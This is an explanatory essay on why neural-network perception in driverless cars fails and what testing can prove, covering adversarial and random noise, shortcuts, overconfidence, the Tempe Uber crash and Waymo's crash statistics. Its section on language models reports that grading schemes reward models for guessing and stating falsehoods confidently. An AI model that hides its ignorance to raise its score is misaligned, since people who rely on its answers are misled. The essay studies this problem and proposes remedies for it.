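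*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests some caution about assuming that random noise is harmless. It measured the stability of 229 networks under both computed attacks and random noise. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.9% accuracy got almost nothing right under computed attacks. The researchers also added random noise to images the network had classified correctly. With noise of up to 0.03 per value, about the size of the 8/255 limit in the earlier attacks, the network classified 97.6% of the noisy copies correctly, which means it got roughly one in 42 wrong. With noise of up to 0.1, it classified only 61.7% correctly.

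More basically, the probability applies only to a particular source of noise. Rain, a shadow or dirt on a lens changes many neighbouring pixels together, whereas independent noise spreads its effect thinly over thousands of directions. A test with pixel noise therefore can't support a claim about weather. Sutton and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary changes in the environment stopped adversarial images from fooling a network, but their own results imply that random noise would rarely do this. They infer that random noise and natural changes affect classifiers in significantly different ways.

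An attacker doesn't draw from any such distribution, and may not have to compute a new change for every image. In the simple model that Sutton and colleagues analyse, if the dimension is high, a change that pushes one image well past the boundary will very probably push other images of the same category across it too.

Random tests still have some value because they can expose a classifier whose boundary lies right next to its data. Sutton and colleagues studied a model in which two categories touch along a flat boundary, and found that noise of a fixed length reverses a roughly constant share of answers, however many dimensions there are. If there is a gap between the categories, the share falls exponentially as dimensions are added. The good separation that engineers want between categories therefore also hides the remaining instability from random tests. If a detector passes, its developer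 can fairly cite the result in a safety case to show that the detector withstands this kind of noise, but not to show that it is stable against attacks.

Adding noise to training images is also a weak remedy. When Sutton and colleagues used very strong noise to train a network to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 84.0%, and computed changes still reversed 74% of its correct answers, down from 87%. Zhang and colleagues used milder noise, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This raised the share of correct answers under random noise of up to 0.1 from 61.7% to 82.3%, but left accuracy under computed attacks below 0.3%. Adversarial training raised both figures, to 96.6% and 46.3%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points.

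### Searching for errors instead of waiting for them

Engineers can find these errors easily if they use what the network computes to choose their tests, rather than testing at random. In the experiments by Sutton and colleagues, an attack that computed one direction and tried 256 step lengths reversed 90% of the correct answers on CIFAR-10. Two thousand random changes, each up to five times as long, reversed the answers for only 2.6% of the same vulnerable images.

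Even a tester without access to the weights can do better than plain sampling. Zhao lists several methods for estimating the probability of rare failures, including adaptive multilevel splitting. This method draws random changes to the input, keeps those that bring the network closest to a wrong answer, makes random variations of them, and repeats. If it keeps the best tenth each time, every round reaches changes about ten times rarer, so 28 rounds can reach a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. To rank changes by how close they come to causing an error, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the gap between the network's score for the correct category and its highest score for a wrong one.

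Researchers began using information from inside the network to guide tests several years ago. Developers of the most critical aircraft software use a criterion called MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the outcome. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted this criterion to neural networks. One version requires pairs of inputs between which one unit switches on or off, the other units in its layer do not, and a unit in the next layer also switches. The search for such pairs also produced adversarial examples. Coverage by itself is weak evidence, however. Sun and colleagues note that a handful of training inputs can be enough to activate every unit in a network at least once.

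All these methods need the correct answer for each new test image. They usually get it by starting from a labelled photograph and changing it so little that the label must still be right. This limits the tests to faults that appear under tiny changes. For example, if a pedestrian detector had learned to rely on crosswalk markings, the tests could not reveal this by adding or removing a crosswalk, because that change would be visible.

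Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, used an image generator to get around this limit. They first planted eight faults by training classifiers on misleading data. One classifier learned to label a building a palace if the sky was clear and a castle if it was cloudy. Their method uses the generator to produce a picture of a palace, so the correct label is known. It then adjusts the generator's internal values, which control features such as shape, position and background, until the classifier labels the picture a castle.

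Dunn and colleagues made 200 such tests for each faulty classifier, each taking less than a minute. For the palaces and castles, about 70% of the tests visibly changed the sky in the way that revealed the fault. Across all eight faults, the share ranged from 9% to 94%, depending on the fault and the direction of the change. Tests that make only imperceptible changes would have revealed none of these faults, because they can't make visible changes such as turning a clear sky cloudy.

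The method also exposed errors that adversarial training doesn't fix. Dunn and colleagues generated tests that fooled an ordinary ImageNet classifier and gave them to two adversarially trained networks, which got only 27% and 24% of them right. On tests made by changing pixels slightly, the two networks got 56% and 53% right. Adversarial training had evidently fixed some of the pixel-level errors, but fewer of the errors that involve larger features.

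Newer generators produce more realistic tests. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, which uses a diffusion model to turn random noise into a picture step by step. For each test, HyNeA adjusts a small auxiliary network until the finished picture makes the system fail, and it needs no earlier examples of similar failures. It found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than existing generators in a comparable time, and people rated its pictures up to 90% more realistic. It works on object detectors as well as classifiers, so it is more relevant to driverless cars, but it considers only the detector's five most confident detections in each image.

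### What a directed search leaves open

Testers can find a failure without finding its cause. Dunn and colleagues could recognise the planted faults because they knew what to look for. When they tested a leading ImageNet classifier, they easily produced hundreds of failures for each pair of categories, but the pictures didn't reveal any simple mistake such as reliance on the sky. An engineer could retrain the network on these pictures without knowing what it had been doing wrong.

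Some of the apparent failures may be reasonable answers, because in earlier experiments by the same team, people judged that only about 80% of the generated images still showed what the label said. The generator also limits what the search can find. Dunn and colleagues planted a fault that made a classifier tell oranges from lemons by the presence of leaves. Tests that started from oranges revealed the fault 69% of the time, but tests that started from lemons revealed it only 11% of the time, probably because the generator rarely produces lemons with leaves.

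As with AutoAttack, a search that finds no instabilities is only weak evidence that there are none. The most efficient searches need the network's weights, which a supplier may not share. A dishonest supplier could also hide faults from any test efficient enough to be practical.

Directed tests don't measure how often a system will fail in use, either. The program searches for failures, so the share of its tests that fail depends on how good the search is, not on how often drivers will meet the scenes it finds. A thousand generated pictures of missed pedestrians prove that the detector can miss pedestrians who look like that. To find out whether it will miss one person a year or one a day, engineers need to know how common such scenes are on the road.

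## Errors that need no attacker

Researchers found most of the errors in the last two sections by computing a perturbation or searching for a failure. Predictors also make mistakes on inputs nobody has tampered with. These mistakes probably endanger pedestrians more than attacks do, because attackers are rare on the road.

### Cues that only happen to match the label

A shortcut is a cue that matches the correct answers in the training data by coincidence. In the best-known example, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier in 2016 to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label a picture "wolf" when the bottom of it was snowy or pale, and "husky" otherwise.

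They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and only 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced the answer, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

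The researchers planted this shortcut, so the experiment can't show how often shortcuts arise by accident. But it shows that people who know the field can miss one when they look at a classifier's answers. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) suggest using the same kind of picture to check whether a pedestrian detector relies on only part of the body. Such a detector would miss anyone who has that part hidden behind a parked car.

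### Equal scores, different networks

Suppose a simple network computes w₁ × (animal score) + w₂ × (snow score) for each picture and answers "wolf" if the total is positive and "husky" otherwise. In the training pictures, both scores are +1 for every wolf and −1 for every husky. A network with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then gives the same totals as one with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so the two have the same loss and the same accuracy on any test set drawn from the same source. A wolf on grass has an animal score of +1 and a snow score of −1. The first network gives it a total of 0.8 and correctly classifies it as a wolf, while the second gives it −0.8 and classifies it as a husky.

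Gradient descent can't correct this. It changes each weight in proportion to the input that weight multiplies, and the two inputs are identical in every training picture. Both weights therefore change by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them keeps its random initial value.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained 50 copies of an ImageNet classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies' accuracy was nearly equal on ordinary test images but varied much more on pixelated ones. Networks that screen eye photographs for diabetic damage likewise agreed closely, except on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

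Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of a text classifier to judge whether one sentence implies another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". In 2022 Jeevesh Juneja, Rachit Bansal and colleagues found that such classifiers fall into distinct groups, including one that largely ignores word order when the kind of text changes and another that uses rules of thumb about syntax.

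However, John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues reported in 2021 that, across many image classifiers and changes of data source, the networks with the best ordinary test scores also tended to do best on the new data. The pattern was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue samples from other hospitals. An ordinary test score is therefore often a fair guide to which network will perform better elsewhere, but it can't rule out a gap like the one McCoy and colleagues found. A developer who retrains a detector on the same data has a new network, and would need to repeat any tests done under changed conditions.

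Neither shortcuts nor underspecification is inherent in the strongest sense. In the example, photographs of huskies in snow would distinguish between the predictors that fit the training data equally well. But the developer has to think of collecting them, and the training loss doesn't reveal that they are missing.

### Confidence far from the training data

A wrong answer does less harm if the network reports low confidence in it. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks can report arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far enough from their training data.

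Multiplying all the numbers in an input by a growing factor α moves the input outwards along a ray. As in the proof of Theorem 2.2, each first-layer unit switches on or off at most once along this ray. After the last switch, each of these units either stays off or has an output that follows a straight line as α grows. The inputs to the second layer then follow straight lines too, so its units also eventually stop switching, and the same holds for every layer up to the output. Past some value of α, the network's score for each category is therefore a straight line in α.

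Networks usually turn scores into confidences with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum. If the scores for two categories are 2α and α, the confidence in the first is

e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + e^α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α))

The network's confidence is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. There is no more evidence for the answer at 10 than at 1. The confidence rises only because one line is steeper than the other, so the gap between them widens. The theorem covers almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two categories' scores depend on the input in exactly the same way.

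Some common remedies don't fix the problem. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T to lower a network's confidence, but with T = 10 the confidence still reaches 99.995%, at α = 100 instead of α = 10. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the confidence here is high.

Changing the architecture does help. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, an older design, gives low confidence on inputs far from its training data. Its scores are sums of terms of the form e^(−γ × distance²), where distance is measured from the input to a training example. If the input is far from every example, all the terms approach zero, so the scores become nearly equal and each of K categories gets a confidence of about 1/K.

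The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and α can't grow forever, but the tendency remains. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels to the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images.

They also tried to remove the overconfidence through training. One method adds noise images to the training set and trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on them. A stronger method first alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, much as adversarial training does with photographs. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 10% would mean complete uncertainty.

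| Images shown to the network | Ordinary training | Noise added | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The stronger method did not reduce accuracy on the original task, but it made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar to the training images but show different kinds of objects. The unfamiliar inputs a driverless car meets are most likely to be of this kind, since an unfamiliar object on the road looks much more like a familiar one than like noise. A later section covers ways to detect unfamiliar inputs while a system is in use.

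Hein and colleagues call the overconfidence "an inherent problem of the neural network architecture". They proved this for ReLU networks with unbounded inputs, regardless of the network's size, data or training, but their counterexample shows that it doesn't hold for every kind of network.

### Why text predictors guess

Language models, which predict the next word of a text, have a similar fault. They state falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, fluently and without any sign of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

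Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns the base model, which is the network after it has learned to imitate a large body of text and before its developers refine it. The base model gives every statement a probability. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and suppose for simplicity that the training text contains no falsehoods. We can then use the model to test whether a statement is valid, accepting it if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E.

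The detector can make two kinds of mistake, and each has a price when the model writes text:

- Suppose it accepts a share a of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so together the model produces them with a probability of at least a.
- Suppose it rejects a share b of the valid statements, counted by how often they occur in the training text. If the model puts the same total probability below the threshold as the training text does, then a share b of its own output also lies there. Valid statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, and the rest must be false.

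If half of the detector's test items are valid and half are false, its error rate is (a + b)/2. Adding the two results gives

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (detector's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model departs from the match assumed in the second case. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss.

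Birthdays follow no pattern, so nothing in the training text helps a model with a birthday it has never seen. To estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem subtracts several correction terms from this figure, so with 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the corrections are so large that the theorem guarantees nothing.

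Other errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The related model R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

The second part of the explanation is that developers could train the base model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined were graded this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points when t = 0.9. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1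 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t.

### How much of the guessing is inherent

Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Their theorem implies that this program must have a large δ, so it can't imitate ordinary text well, but nobody needs it to do that.

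Measurements of current models support them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The firm said it penalises wrong answers because other tests encourage models to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. In an October 2026 post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the firm reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

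All of these are neural networks that predict text, so a difference of this size must come mainly from how developers train and run them. Settings alone can change the rate. The 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon was at high reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis lists the same model at 4% with medium effort. A lower rate does not have to mean fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

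A low rate doesn't by itself make a model better, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. Suppose one model gets 70% of questions right and has a rate of 50%, and another gets 40% right and has a rate of 4%. The first gives a false answer to 15% of all questions, which is half of the 30% it doesn't get right. The second gives a false answer to only 2.4% but leaves nearly 58% unanswered. Which model is better depends on the use. A lawyer checking citations would probably prefer the second.

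A model will therefore inevitably lack some facts, but stating a falsehood instead of admitting this is largely a result of training. The rate was still 4%, however, and nobody has shown that a widely useful model can reach zero.

A driverless car can't solve its problem the same way. It can classify an object as unknown, but it is still moving towards the object, and other software has to decide what to do.

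### The Tempe crash, second by second

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018 had such a category, called "other". The table is a shortened version of the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 45 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
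|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

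The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It dropped the past positions each time it reclassified the object. An object newly classed as "other" had neither a history nor a goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Even when a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Before the last 1.5 seconds, it never predicted that she would enter the car's path.

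With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency and then, by design, did nothing for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system sounded no alert when the delay began. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², although police tests indicated that the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road. If braking within the limit could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to make the impact less severe. Instead, it planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

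### The classifier's error and the system's failure

Sämann and colleagues call a wrong output from a network an error, and wrong behaviour by the complete vehicle a failure. An error need not cause a failure. In Tempe, the classifier never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and kept changing its answer. The classifier was probably a neural network, though the NTSB describes its outputs rather than its design. If so, its wrong outputs were errors in Sämann and colleagues' sense.

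Uber's engineers designed the rule that discarded the pedestrian's past positions. If the software had kept them, they would have shown something moving sideways across the road, whatever its label. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might also have predicted the crossing from her observed speed. It is therefore hard to see how either the unstable classification or the rule on its own would have led to the crash.

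Action suppression was a design decision, but Uber made it because the system's perception was unreliable, and it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later removed action suppression and saw no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking in automated mode, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A track test by the British firm Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

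After the crash, Uber replayed the sensor data through newer software. Uber reported that the system would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result can't separate the two causes, because Uber had changed both the perception software and the rules for handling its output. The replay also tested the software on the very case Uber had been trying to fix.

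The last safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. The NTSB found that she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and that an attentive driver would probably have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber seldom checked its in-car videos, and had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash.

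### Who answered for it

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor, Sheila Polk, decided that Uber was not criminally liable, as the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor in Vasquez's case replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

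Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and the company did not return to public roads until December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. But the criminal proceedings did not decide whether the classifier, or the rules built around it, fell short of what the law requires. The NTSB's findings could not settle that question in a civil court either, because US law bars its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

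## What miles driven and hours flown can prove about rare failures

One way to estimate how often a driverless car will fail is to drive it for a long time and count the serious accidents. These are rare even with human drivers, so the count may stay at zero for a long time. An engineer then has to work out how much they can conclude about the failure rate from a record with no serious accidents.

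### The 3/λ rule

Suppose a car has the same small probability λ of a fatal accident in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. The probability that it drives n miles without a fatal accident is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, an engineer needs a test that a car with a rate of λ would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

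n ≈ 3/λ

This means that a car with a rate of λ or worse had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being safe.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time was 55 cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would require only 3.9 million miles without one.

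A real fleet will have accidents sooner or later, and each one raises the number of miles required. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Proving that a car is safer than human drivers can take far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's true death rate were 20% lower, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate were only 5% lower, the test would need 215 billion miles, because similar death rates produce similar numbers of deaths.

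### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

The best-known requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ flight hours. By the 3/λ rule, demonstrating this takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

The requirement is reasonable. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies roughly 10⁸ hours of flying, so the test would need 30 times as many hours as the whole fleet would fly in its working life.

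Littlewood and Strigini were writing about ordinary software, long before anyone proposed putting large neural networks in aircraft. So were Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers who considered two ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and rejected both.

One approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the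 total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about once in several billion hours. But some inputs are hard for every team, so the versions may share errors. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers could test the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

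Some systems are exceptions. One that receives a single input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could complete the necessary tests in 16 days. This doesn't help with a pedestrian detector, because a car's camera produces many images a second. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on what else engineers know about it.

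### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a car before they drive it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe (the prior) with the test results. Unlike the 3/λ rule, it gives a probability that the car is safe enough, but that probability can depend heavily on the prior.

Littlewood and Strigini show that if we start with almost no prior knowledge of a system and see it run for t hours without a failure, its chance of surviving another t hours is only 50%. An engineer who wants an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours must therefore first observe 10⁹ failure-free hours.

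A stronger prior helps, but a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the car meets a design goal g, a failure rate well below λ. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer.

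If there have been no deaths, the worst case is easy to describe. If the car met its goal, it only just did so, with a rate of exactly g. If it didn't, its rate is barely above λ, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose by driving. The confidence after n miles is then

θe^(−gn) / [θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−λn)]

The table applies the method to the human death rate, with a design goal 100 times lower and a required confidence of 95%. The method also needs a floor, the lowest death rate possible for any car, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' example value of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile.

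| Confidence before driving that the car meets its goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs a quarter of the miles that the 3/λ rule requires. One who starts with 50% needs about the full number, and one who starts with 10% needs more.

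A single death greatly weakens the evidence that a car met its goal, because it changes the worst case. The least favourable assumption is now that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect, with a rate at the floor. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car missed its goal. This assumption sounds generous to the car but leads to the harshest conclusion. Zhao and colleagues warn about the opposite mistake, in which an assessor picks a prior that seems cautious and gets an overly optimistic result.

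The method's result is only reliable if the initial 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations and on a simple backup system that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods. A developer's track record could also support it. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n. The assessor should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. But a "success" here is a system that really had the very low failure rate, so somebody would first have had to establish that rate for each of the eight earlier systems.

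Regulators can also let the evidence build up in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a policy by Bishop and colleagues that limits exposure at first and expands deployment as growing evidence of safe driving justifies it.

### What breaks the calculation

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Developers update their software often, and strictly speaking, miles driven before an update are evidence about a different system. At four million miles a week, a fleet would need more than a year on one version to reach 275 million miles. An assessor can carry over some of the old evidence, but only by arguing that the update didn't make the car worse. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to handle updates by asking the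 assessor for beliefs about the failure rates before and after the change.

Moving a car to another city causes a similar problem. A detector that fails only in snow will have a perfect record in Phoenix, however far the car drives there. The older software literature had no solution either; Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could not use failure data from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

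Missing records make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a third of failures go unrecorded, a failure-free record must be 50% longer to support the same claim, 4.5/λ instead of 3/λ. Records can also be too vague to show, for example, whether a safety monitor's four errors were unnecessary braking or failures to brake for a pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad prove that an assessor who tries to allow for this ambiguity conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. They also note that when a monitor does brake, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise and have to reconstruct it with a model.

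The miles may not be independent either. If a car drives the same quiet street a thousand times, the later trips add little evidence. All the cars in a fleet share the same predictor, so an unfamiliar type of road sign could cause many accidents in a week after years with none. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) study tests in which one failure changes the chance of another. How much this dependence matters is unsettled. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) report a belief among researchers that the effect is negligible when failures are absent or rare, but they call for further, preferably conservative, studies.

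Simulation seems to offer as many miles as anyone could want. By 2020 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times as many as it had driven on roads. The difficulty is that a simulator contains only what its developers thought to include. Let the true failure rate be

λ = λ(failures the simulator can produce) + λ(failures it cannot produce)

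Simulated miles can reduce an engineer's estimate of the first term as far as computing power allows, but they don't affect the second. If developers use the same three adult figures to train and test a pedestrian detector, the tests can't reveal whether it misses people who look different. Littlewood and Strigini make a related point about conventional software. Faster computers have made very long tests practical, so the main doubt now is whether testers can trust the simulated environment and the program that checks each output.

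### Waymo's record

Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could drive enough miles to prove a car safe before its release. Waymo has since accumulated miles after release by carrying paying passengers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

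| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures for Waymo come mostly from crash reports that US regulators require. They count every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, except when it was legally parked. The benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters a lot because the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

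The published totals imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Waymo uses an exact Poisson method, a standard way to calculate how much a count of random events could vary by chance. For 183 crashes, it gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 157 to 212, which corresponds to a reduction of 79% to 85% if the human benchmark is exactly right.

The benchmark is less certain than that interval suggests. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is outside the interval. The correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. But the correction can't explain the whole result, because the benchmarks for airbag deployments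 and serious injuries don't include it, and the reductions measured against them are at least as large.

The comparison group also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver in a new car. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven models. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

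Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the benchmark does not account for the time of day. The analysis pools every version of the software since the service began. The resulting average shows whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it could hide a decline in safety after a recent update. Waymo says it relies on a separate safety case to approve each new version.

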